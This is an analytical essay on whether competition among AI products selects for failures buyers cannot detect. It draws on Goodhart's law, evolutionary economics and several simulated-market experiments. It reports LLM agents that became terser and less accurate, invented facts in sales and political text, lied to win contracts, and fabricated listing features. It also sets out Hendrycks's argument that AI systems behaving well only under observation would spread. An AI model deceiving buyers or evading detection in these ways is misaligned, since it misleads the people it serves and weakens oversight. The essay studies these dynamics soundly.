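# Market competition as an optimizer that keeps undetected AI failures

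## The claim, its terms and a worked example

Buyers of AI systems keep the ones that seem to work and drop the ones that let them down, but they can only act on failures they notice. A transcription program that crashes every morning will lose its customers within weeks, while one that occasionally leaves out the word "not" may keep them for years, because hardly anyone checks the transcript against the recording. Some writers on AI risk argue from cases like this that competition removes the failures buyers can see and leaves the rest, so a competitive market can work like an optimizer for hidden failure even though no developer, buyer or investor wants that result.

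An "optimizer" here is a process of variation, copying and selection, which need not involve a mind, that pushes a population toward some trait, as natural selection pushed moths on sooty trees toward darker wings. People disagree about whether the market for AI products is such a process and whether it favours hidden failure. A long tradition in economics starts from nearly the opposite expectation, that competition rewards sellers whose products work.

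A failure counts as undetected if the buyer, meaning the person who decides whether to keep the system, does not notice it or notices it without tracing it to the system. For example, if a bank's customers find its chatbot misleading but their complaints never reach the manager who renews the contract, the failure is undetected. The detection rate is the probability that, within one period such as a quarter, the buyer notices a given failure and drops the system because of it.

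Buyers cannot inspect quality itself, so they rely on a proxy, an observable measure such as sales, star ratings or passed tests that stands in for what they want. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and describes four variants. In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the error in it. If a score equals true quality plus random noise, the top scorers' true quality will on average be lower than their scores. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the population into a range where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, someone intervenes to raise the measure and in doing so breaks its connection to the goal. In the adversarial variant, other agents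 exploit the measure to pursue their own goals.

A product's clean market record reflects both its soundness and its luck in having failures go unnoticed, so the regressional variant of Goodhart's law is the natural starting point for thinking about undetected failure. It is also the mildest variant, because products with better records are still better on average, though not as good as their records suggest.

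The definition refers to a goal that the optimizer intends, but a market as a whole intends nothing, so the buyers' goal has to be used instead. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) partly addresses this problem with the concept of accidental steering. This happens when several agents alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and so cause a Goodhart failure that the agent who suffers it could not have caused alone. The agents need not coordinate or intend harm.

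### Iteration and what it cannot repair

The best-known version of the argument is in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth observes that people in most technical fields try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. This loop works well, but only on problems that people can see when they try the design.

In Wentworth's example, a software executive who worries about errors pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on the manager's dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers fix some bugs, but they also learn to remove the messages the program issues when it detects a problem, so the software begins to fail silently. Customers notice no difference at first, but their experience gets worse over time because unseen problems pile up and nobody works on them.

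Wentworth thinks the same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Raters overlook some mistakes systematically, so training favours mistakes in exactly those places. This requires no cunning on the model's part, and Wentworth expects it even in weak systems. He makes the same point about companies, where employees need not be trying to hide anything because "selection pressure suffices." (Selection pressure is the tendency of a process of keeping, dropping and copying to make some traits more common than others.)

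The executive's developers, though, see an incentive and deliberately game it, while the market claim is supposed to hold even without deliberate gaming. Another of Wentworth's examples, leaded petrol, is closer to the claim. It made engines run more smoothly, but the harm took decades to appear, too long for any laboratory test to catch.

Wentworth also tested the market version on a household product, the portable air conditioner with one hose. The machine blows hot air out of the window, and the house draws in warm outside air through its gaps to replace it. Buyers feel the cool air in front of the machine and, he argued, do not blame it for the warmth elsewhere. In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth predicted that a second hose would widen the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature by at least 50 percent. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected an increase of 33 to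 43 percent.

Both were wrong. Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) that the gap widened by 10 percent with the fan on low and 19 percent with it on high. He then compared both arrangements with a run with the machine off. By that measure, the second hose, which costs about $20, roughly doubled the cooling, from 2.6 to 5.1 degrees Fahrenheit. He had not planned this comparison and told readers to be suspicious of it. Commenters objected that anyone who wants a two-hose model can buy one, and that the one-hose machine had made the room comfortable anyway, so its buyers may prefer something cheaper and less fiddly.

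This is weak evidence for the general claim, because Wentworth admitted that he had cherry-picked the example, and its main test went against him. But the episode illustrates how hard it can be to judge the size of a hidden flaw. Two people who had argued about the physics at length were both far off about the result, and an ordinary shopper has far less information than they did.

### Selection without intent

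Wentworth's loop concerns engineers. The classic source for the step from engineers to whole markets is *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950). Alchian asked how economists can predict what firms will do when managers cannot know which decision will bring the most profit. He answered that the managers' reasoning may not matter, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever anyone in them was trying to do.

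He asks the reader to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by car, each choosing a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the travellers will be after a day's driving, though none of them planned anything. If the petrol stations then move to a different road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver changes route. A developer whose product happens to fail where customers never look is like the driver who happened to pick the right road, and benefits without anyone having to conceal the failures.

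Alchian's claim is modest, and two of its limits matter here. First, he expected selection to produce only relative superiority, whereas Milton Friedman, who used a similar argument, expected firms to behave as if they maximized profit (Barnett and Levinthal 2017, *Special Issue Introduction*). By the same reasoning, a surviving AI product need only be less visibly bad than its rivals. Second, Alchian wrote that a firm can improve by trial and error only if it can classify each trial as a success or a failure, and he thought economic life rarely met the conditions for such a search to reach an optimum. Wentworth's objection to iterative design is essentially about a case where that classification goes wrong.

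According to Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, evolutionary economists value this paper as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximization. The paper can also support either side of the present argument. Selection acts on realized profit, so whether competition removes a failure depends on whether that failure ever costs the seller money.

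### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that buyers have 1,000 AI systems in use. Of these, 800 are sound, 100 have an easy-to-see failure that buyers catch with probability 0.5 each quarter, and 100 have a hard-to-see failure that buyers catch with probability 0.02 each quarter. Buyers drop a system as soon as they catch its failure, never drop a sound one, and, for now, don't replace the systems they drop. After t quarters, the expected number of systems still in use is 100 × 0.5^t for those with easy-to-see failures and 100 × 0.98^t for those with hard-to-see failures.

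| Quarters elapsed | Easy-to-see failures left | Hard-to-see failures left | Failing share of all deployments | Hard-to-see share of failing systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 98 | 15.6% | 66.2% |
| 2 | 25 | 96 | 13.1% | 79.3% |
| 4 | 6.3 | 92 | 11.0% | 93.7% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 85 | 9.7% | 99.5% |

After two years, the market has halved the share of deployments that fail. But nearly all the remaining failures are hard to see, so a buyer who expects them to resemble past failures, which were mostly obvious, will look for the wrong kind of failure.

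The record of incidents overstates how much the systems have improved. Buyers catch about 52 failures in the first quarter (50 of one kind and 2 of the other) and about 2 in the eighth. Reported failures therefore fall by a factor of about 24, while the number of failing systems in use at the start of the quarter falls only from 200 to about 88.

The result changes little if buyers replace the systems they drop. Suppose each replacement comes from the original mix, 80 percent sound and 10 percent with each kind of failure. After eight quarters, about 902 of the 1,000 systems are sound, 1 has an easy-to-see failure and 97 have a hard-to-see one. The number with hard-to-see failures rises at first, to about 104 after two quarters, because some buyers who drop a system with an easy-to-see failure replace it with one that has a hard-to-see failure.

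### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that markets select for hidden failure can mean any of three things, which can be called filtering, spread and search. Evidence for one often doesn't support another.

In the example, competition only filters existing systems. Buyers remove some of them, and hidden failures make up a larger share of the failures that remain. Hidden failures do not become more common relative to sound systems, and their share of all deployments falls from 10 percent to 9.6 percent. If filtering is all that competition does, a market with poor detection still removes some failures, which is better than removing none.

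A stronger claim is that hidden failures spread, meaning that systems with them become more common relative to sound ones. This requires the flaw to come with a commercial advantage. Skipping a verification step might make a product cheaper and faster, or a confident tone might please users while hiding guesswork. Biologists would call the flaw and the advantage correlated traits, which change together, so selection on one also changes the other.

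How large must the advantage be? Take the number of sound systems as a fixed baseline and let a be the extra growth per quarter that the flaw brings, before anyone detects it. Buyers then drop a fraction d of the flawed systems, where d is the detection rate. Each quarter the flawed population changes by a factor of (1−d)(1+a), so it gains on the sound one only if (1−d)(1+a) exceeds 1. Rearranged, the condition is

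a > d/(1−d).

With d at 0.5, a flawed product would have to double its numbers every quarter to avoid shrinking. With d at 0.02, an advantage of slightly over 2 percent is enough. If the advantage is 5 percent, the 100 systems with hard-to-see failures become about 126 after two years and about 314 after ten, against the same 800 sound ones. Competitors can undo this result by getting the advantage without the flaw. A rival that is just as fast and also sound keeps the 5 percent and loses nothing to detection, so the flawed product shrinks relative to it. The flaw's spread therefore depends on how closely it is tied to the advantage, which is as much an engineering question as a market one.

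Search is stronger still, because the population comes to contain failures that are better hidden than any it started with. Selection among existing products cannot do that by itself. It also needs new variants that inherit whatever made the survivors survive. Alchian identified imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Firms copy what successful firms have in common, often without knowing which part caused the success, and their imperfect copies sometimes introduce something new by accident. A developer who imitates a popular chatbot might copy its undetected faults along with its conversational style.

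It is less clear whether that counts as inheritance in the required sense. Dollimore, writing about organizations in general, holds that a population of them can evolve in Darwin's sense if one specifies the inheritance mechanism properly. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will also act among AI systems.

The arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that customers alone could drive much of a search. Once failures are already hard to see, hiding them better brings little extra benefit. A variant with a detection rate of 0.01 gains only about 1 percent a quarter on a parent with a rate of 0.02, and random variation in sales would easily exceed that. But a developer who generates thousands of variants in a week and releases only those that pass a test can select far more strongly than customers who switch suppliers once a year, and the faults that survive will be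 the ones the test misses.

Manheim and Garrabrant make much the same distinction in a footnote. Their basic model keeps only the possibilities in a fixed set that score above a threshold, which corresponds to filtering. They mention evolutionary selection as a separate case, in which the states selected in one generation give rise to the next. Only spread and search resemble optimization. Filtering follows almost from the definition of an undetected failure, so a writer can easily establish filtering and then write as though they had established search.

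### Why reliability might pay

This arithmetic does not show what detection rates are. People who expect markets to reward reliability have good grounds for thinking that the rates are often high, or that sellers have reason to act as if they were.

One reason is that buyers purchase repeatedly. A subscription gives the buyer a new chance to notice a failure every quarter. Even at a detection rate of 0.02 per quarter, buyers will have caught 55 percent of the hard-to-see failures after ten years. That is slow for the buyer, but a seller whose business depends on keeping customers for that long stands to lose future sales from the start.

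Reputation works faster because buyers talk to each other. Suppose a product has 100 users, far fewer than the millions who use popular AI products. If each has an independent 2 percent chance per quarter of noticing the product's flaw, and whoever notices tells the rest, the probability that the flaw comes out in a given quarter is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. The flaw would then need a growth advantage of more than 650 percent a quarter to spread.

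Much depends on the word "independent", because a hundred buyers who all lack the means to check an answer are no better off than one. That may be the usual situation for what economists call a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. In a law-review article on reputation as a check on sellers, Arbel (2024) attributes what people say about products to the effort that gossip takes, to spite and gratitude, and to herd behaviour, but proposes making reputation more robust so that consumers can keep their freedom to choose without losing welfare.

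Not every buyer has to be an expert for market feedback to work. In the discussion under Harms's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth's essay, a commenter who appears to be Wentworth concedes that it can work where a "nontrivial fraction" of consumers can recognize problems. In the same exchange, Harms imagines a laboratory full of researchers who inspect a model's internal workings and set traps for bad behaviour. His example illustrates how people can raise a detection rate by working at it, though he puts the chance of iterating safely to a fully controllable advanced AI at only about 11 percent.

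Markets may even pay firms to find hidden AI failures. *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that where buyers make predictable mistakes, firms will emerge to profit from helping them choose better. Its example is index funds, which grew popular as an alternative for investors who overrate their ability to pick winners. Independent testers of AI systems could make a living in the same way, and a competitor who finds a rival's hidden flaw has a strong incentive to publicize it.

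A liability rule makes the seller bear the cost of a failure. Suppose a hidden flaw adds 5 percent to a seller's quarterly profit and has a 2 percent chance per quarter of coming to light. The flaw stops being profitable on average once discovery costs the seller more than two and a half quarters' profit, and a disaster at one large customer could cost far more than that. Wentworth, in what again appears to be his comment under the air-conditioner prediction, agreed that liability would help a great deal if people generally notice problems, but doubted that it would help if they don't, since nobody sues over a harm that nobody has traced. But liability can work even when the harm isn't obvious at first, as long as an investigator might trace it later and the penalty is large enough to make up for the low chance of discovery. A seller who expects such a penalty has reason to look for failures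 that no customer has found yet, and is usually best placed to find them because it has the logs, the engineers and the earlier versions to compare.

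## Simulated markets in which competition made AI systems worse

In the worked example, competition could remove some of the failing systems but could not make any system worse. Competition can make systems worse only if successful systems pass on their traits, through copying or further training. Several groups of researchers have built small artificial markets where this happens, and in the three best known, the AI systems got worse at something a buyer would care about.

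### Twenty agents doing arithmetic for pay

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay. Every agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. The first twenty prompts were rewordings of one plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions and submit a number.

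Each run lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). They had no calculator, and the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could either work out the answer in its visible reply or guess.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, here called the accuracy market, it also paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, it paid no fines but was charged 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the program chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The request did not mention accuracy, length or money.

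Repeatedly rewriting a prompt might change it in some direction even without selection, so the researchers added neutral runs without payments or bankruptcies. In these runs, the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen survivors. Each of the three set-ups had ten runs.

Under the payment rules, an agent in the accuracy market had to get 80 percent of its answers right to break even, and three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a new agent. An agent in the token market broke even at 100 tokens per answer. At the start, the agents got about 37 percent of answers right and wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so the average agent in either market lost a little over 200 units a round and was on course to go bankrupt within five rounds.

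| Runs | What an agent paid for | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 500 per wrong answer | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 1 per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | nothing | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The rise in the neutral runs was not statistically significant, but it means some of the accuracy market's climb to 94 percent may not have come from competition. Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, and elaborate prompts seem to lead to more careful arithmetic. Agents in the accuracy market still finished significantly more accurate than the neutral ones. They also used more tokens, but that difference could be chance. The token market's result is firmer, because accuracy there fell to 10 percent even though any drift was upward.

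The two markets favoured different prompts. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. When the experiment stopped, the average agent was still writing 160 tokens and losing 60 units a round, so the pressure to write less had not eased.

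### Why accuracy fell

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was tied to token use, which the market charged for, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. Across the 1,751 agents that appeared in all the runs, agents' average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line. A language model usually does better on a long multiplication when it writes out the intermediate steps, which takes more tokens. Prompts that saved tokens therefore also tended to produce errors, and the market copied them because they used fewer tokens.

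These are correlated traits in the biological sense. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral runs (0.78) as in the two markets, which indicates that the model produces it and selection only exploited it. In terms of the growth condition in the previous section, the flaw came with a commercial advantage that no rival could get without it. That would presumably change if the agents had a calculator, since a terse agent could then also be right. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the arithmetic task because they already knew of the link between accuracy and length, and they expect other such links to be harder for developers to foresee.

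Scheming, in which an AI system pursues an aim of its own and hides it from its overseers, cannot explain the collapse. The agents never learned the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt. They got no feedback on their answers and remembered nothing between rounds, and the copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts knew no more than they did. Unlike Alchian's drivers, who chose their roads, these agents did not know there was anything to choose. This makes the experiment an unusually clear example of an optimizer without an agent. But the researchers supplied the copying, variation and bankruptcies, so the experiment does not show whether real AI markets meet the conditions for evolution, which is disputed. They also used only one model and adjusted some settings in a pilot run.

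### Unpriced and undetected failures

The token market does not directly show competition preserving failures that buyers cannot see, because no buyer in it was looking for errors and missing them. The lost accuracy was unpriced, meaning that it cost the seller nothing, whether or not anyone knew about it. The researchers could see the loss because they scored every answer, but the payment rule gave 100 units for right and wrong answers alike.

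When wrong answers did cost money, the same process of bankruptcy and copying produced agents that were right 94 percent of the time. Someone who expects markets to reward reliability could cite this experiment as fairly as someone who expects the opposite.

The two sorts of failure can, however, look the same to a seller. A seller's expected loss from an error is the chance that the buyer catches it multiplied by the penalty, which is zero if either number is zero. The token market therefore also works as a model of buyers who care about accuracy but never check it. Pilgrim and colleagues similarly note that poor agents should do badly where buyers verify the work, but that in some domains buyers cannot or do not.

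The difference shows up when someone tries to fix the problem. An unpriced failure needs only a new payment rule, while an undetected one also needs someone who can tell when to apply it. Suppose a market charged for both tokens and errors, but collected the fine of 500 only on the errors that the buyer caught. (Pilgrim and colleagues propose a mixed market as a next step but have not run one.) Compare an agent typical of the end of the token market, with 160 tokens and 10 percent accuracy, to one typical of the end of the accuracy market, with 443 tokens and 94 percent. The careful agent spends 283 units more on each answer and makes 0.84 fewer errors. If q is the share of errors that the buyer catches, care pays only when

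0.84 × 500 × q > 283,

which means that q must exceed 0.67. A buyer who catches half the errors would still end up with silent calculators. A buyer who catches 2 percent of them would have to raise the fine to about 17,000 units, nearly 170 times the pay for an answer, to get careful ones.

The agents searched for cheaper prompts and found them, but the experiment could not have selected for better-hidden errors. Nobody's decision depended on how an answer looked, so an agent gained nothing by making a wrong answer look right.

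### Models trained on what an audience chose

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes an experiment in which success depended only on the audience's impression. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competitions that leave all the competitors worse off. El and Zou had two small models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

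The model wrote two versions of each item. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then picked the one they would buy from, vote for or like. Each had a short biography, and some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the less popular version and trained the model to write more like the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave for their choices.

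Both methods worked, though unevenly. In contests against its untrained version, where a 50 percent win rate would be a tie, Qwen gained 7.5 percentage points on social media with text feedback but almost nothing in sales. Llama gained about 6 points in sales with either method. El and Zou then had GPT-4o, a larger model, look for several kinds of harm in texts about 1,024 new items for each job. The table gives the share of texts in which it found them.

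| Harm | Model | Untrained | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
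| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Most of these rates rose, but from a low base. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, El and Zou report relative increases, which sound much larger. Their most striking figure, 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is a real change, but the "14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's move from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, about three more pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the rate was 2.54 percent for both the untrained and trained models, so the whole increase comes from the remaining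 check.

The abstract also wrongly pairs results from different training methods or models. It sets the 14.0 percent rise in deception beside a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the deception came from text feedback and the sales gain from rejection fine-tuning. For elections, it sets Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes beside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Qwen gained 2.4 percent in votes from the training that produced those increases.

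"Disinformation" is a strong word for what GPT-4o checked, which was whether the text contained any number or quantitative claim absent from the source. This test would flag a true figure taken from elsewhere and miss a falsehood that contained no number. One post it flagged gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta as 80, where the article had at least 78. In the sales task, one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, and a buyer reading only the pitch could not have known that the product description never mentioned this.

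The extra dishonesty can explain only a small part of the gains in win rate. The share of Qwen's posts with invented numbers rose by about 3.1 percentage points. Even if each additional post of this kind had turned an even contest into a certain win, that would account for only 1.6 points of the 7.5-point rise in Qwen's win rate. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation accounts for less than 0.2 points of a rise of nearly 6. GPT-4o may have missed some falsehoods, but on these figures the dishonesty looks more like a by-product of learning to persuade than the main reason the models won more often.

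If so, a competitor might get most of the advantage without the harm, and this seems to have happened in some cases. Llama's disinformation rate on social media fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent while its posts became more popular. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The link between winning and harm therefore depended on the audience, whereas the link between accuracy and length in the arithmetic market held in every set-up.

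El and Zou checked one of their results on people. They showed paid volunteers pairs of sales pitches, and the volunteers preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56 percent). That is very close to the gain in the simulation, so what the model learned from simulated shoppers carried over to human ones. The significance test treats the choices as independent, although 38 people made about 24 each. The volunteers also chose between descriptions and never received a product, so the experiment could not test whether buyers would later discover the invented claims and go elsewhere. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrication, because they can draw on outside knowledge.

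This comes closer to undetected failure than the arithmetic market does. By design, the simulated shoppers could not detect invented facts, since they saw only the pitches and never came back for a second purchase. The populist language did not go undetected, because the voters read all of it and liked it.

However, a training program did the optimizing in this experiment, not a market. The program picked the winner of each contest and adjusted the model's weights to make similar texts more likely. No customer dropped a supplier and no firm failed. Companies can do the same in-house, and the previous section gave reasons to think that such testing selects much more strongly than customers do. The experiment is best read as showing what a developer may get by training hard on a proxy such as sales, whatever the developer's reason for doing so.

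### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a contract and knew they were competing. Each had a private profile of its true skills, costs and schedule. In one of the fifty scenarios, the client needs a web shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is cheap enough but needs 21 days, and the other is fast enough but costs at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders wrote. It also played an auditor, who compared their claims with the profiles afterwards and did not affect the outcome.

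After a session, a bidder reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its own instructions. When those instructions did not mention deception, the share of contracts won by OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 percent. The other five models also won more and lied at a higher rate.

Ying and colleagues present this as deception emerging spontaneously and becoming an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rivals with a different strategy cannot displace. Their experiment is too small to show that, because the agents rewrote their instructions only once and there was no population in which a rival strategy could spread. The six models were also deceptive before any rewriting, telling at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 percent of sessions. The low starting win rates are puzzling too. No model won more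 than 12 percent of the single-round contests as either first or second bidder, although each contest had two bidders and the client's task was to choose one.

Agents told to compete honestly could still win. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Google's Gemini won every contract when advised to be truthful, though about 40 percent of turns under that advice still contained a falsehood. The advice to deceive transferred better to new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen both won every contract in those scenarios when advised to deceive, while Qwen won 67 percent when advised to be honest. But clients in the arena never receive the finished website, so they cannot punish a lie, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the arena leaves out long-term reputation.

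It is unclear whether more capable models resist such pressure better. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), all ten models tested misbehaved more in a simulation of economic desperation, by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the largest increases were mostly in the more capable models. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) followed twelve models running simulated businesses and found no correlation between a model's capability and how often its emails were misaligned.

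### Markets that put a price on lying

In the bidding arena, the client cannot detect a lie and the bidder faces no penalty for telling one, so the arena cannot show which of these two conditions matters. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating them. Its buyers and sellers were all copies of GPT-4o, and a buyer always learned a product's true quality after paying for it. A seller earned $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. In one version of the market, buyers could only leave a bad rating. In the other, sellers could also back a product advertised as good with a warrant, an $8 deposit that a cheated buyer could claim.

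With ratings alone, an average run had 45.8 counterfeit sales, about 13 percent of all transactions. With warrants available, it had 14.0, or 3 percent, and honest trade grew enough that sellers as a group earned more. Buyers could see the same failures in both versions, so the drop must come from what a failure cost the seller. That cost still depended on buyers challenging the lies they saw. A seller who attaches a warrant and lies can expect to earn $6 minus $8 times the chance of a challenge, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once buyers challenge more than a quarter of such lies.

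The size of the effect is uncertain. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied a lot. When Lei and colleagues let the sellers exchange messages and put them under financial pressure, there were fewer than ten counterfeit sales per run under ratings alone, compared with 45.8 in the calmer market. During a simulated price war, warrants made little difference to cheating.

Real platforms seldom learn the truth about every sale. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a market in which the platform sees only complaints. Some misled buyers don't complain, and a few satisfied buyers complain by mistake. AI merchants wrote listings for products with known attributes. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 percent of the attributes they added were false, even though they were instructed to be honest. Four AI models acting as shoppers preferred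 a listing with a made-up feature to the honest one at least 80 percent of the time.

Yang and colleagues then made complaints lower a merchant's rating and sales. This alone hardly changed how much the merchants invented. They cut back only when a short note after each fall in their score prompted them to reconsider what might have caused it. With the note and a memory of having received it, the two worst offenders reduced the false share of their added claims by about 60 percentage points. Before the note, the merchants had not connected the penalty with their own listings. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulation, bankruptcy removed inaccurate agents whether or not they understood why.

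Even a well-designed penalty leaves room for some lying, and the room grows as detection gets worse. Let d be the chance that a misled buyer complains and e the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. To avoid punishing honest merchants, the platform forgives complaints up to a level slightly above e, say e(1 + m). If a fraction f of a merchant's added claims is false and every false claim reaches a buyer, the expected complaint rate is df + e(1 − f). Setting this equal to the forgiven level gives the most that a calculating merchant can invent without any penalty:

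f = me/(d − e).

Suppose that 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain and that the platform forgives complaint rates of up to 7.5 percent, so that m is 0.5. If half of all misled buyers complain, the merchant can safely invent about 6 percent of its added claims. If only a tenth of them complain, it can invent half. Yang and colleagues also assume that buyers scrutinize highly rated merchants less, which would let the highest-rated merchants lie the most. They therefore make the penalty steeper for those merchants, but the platform cannot estimate from complaints alone how much steeper it should be.

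## The dispute over whether AI products evolve or are bred

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether products in real markets pass on their traits, as the agents in the simulated markets did. If products don't pass on their traits, competition can only filter out some products and keep others.

### Three conditions that are easy to meet

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI products evolve. He starts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants propagate faster than others. None of these requires genes, and Hendrycks thinks AI development meets them all. Developers build many different systems. They adapt or imitate existing ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse older data and designs. Products that sell well attract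 improvements and imitators. Web browsers went through a similar process. Users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer for better rivals such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the technology underlying Chrome.

Hendrycks puts the argument about hidden failure in evolutionary terms. Any trait that gets a system adopted will spread, and he lists being useful and only appearing useful as separate traits. People who know less than the system they are judging will reward it for saying what they already believe. They will copy the systems that reach their goals most effectively, even by harmful or illegal means, "as long as we do not detect their bad behavior".

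Hendrycks applies it to deception. If a few systems in a large population can behave well under observation and badly afterwards, people will switch off the bad systems they catch and leave these few running, so the deceptive trait becomes more common. This step alone is only filtering, since it makes deceptive systems more common relative to clumsy ones but not relative to honest ones. To spread faster than honest systems, they need some advantage, and he offers one. A company can tell its AI agent never to break the law, or just not to get caught. The second instruction leaves the agent more options, so the agent does better whenever an undetected offence would be profitable.

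Hendrycks also claims that competition has already made AI systems harder to inspect. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could read. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is far stronger, but its moves are much harder to explain. If people find fewer faults in systems that are harder to inspect, then better performance came with a lower detection rate, and that combination lets a flaw spread.

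The argument's weakness is that the three conditions are so easy to meet. Hendrycks's own table of things that evolve includes languages, musical genres, legal systems and car designs. If a population meets the conditions, we know that some of its traits will spread, but not whether they will be the dangerous ones.

### Copying that is too poor or too exact

An older objection is that companies do not copy themselves well enough to evolve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made it in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He granted that companies compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies. But a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, because much of a company's character comes from the people who run it, and a spin-off cannot copy them. If each company passed on half of what set it apart from its rivals, about 6 percent would remain after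 four generations, too little for selection to build on. Yudkowsky compared bankruptcy to the death of stars. The stars we see tend to be long-lived because the others have burned out, but new stars do not inherit that longevity, so stars never evolve ways to last longer.

Software seems to escape this objection. A developer can run millions of identical copies of a model, and the last has the same faults as the first, so a hidden flaw in a popular product reaches every customer. But exact copying creates the opposite problem, because it leaves selection no differences to act on. Yudkowsky discussed this in the part of his essay about tiny self-copying machines. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich likewise argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution needs faithful but imperfect copying. They class most computer viruses as marginal cases because the viruses multiply without varying.

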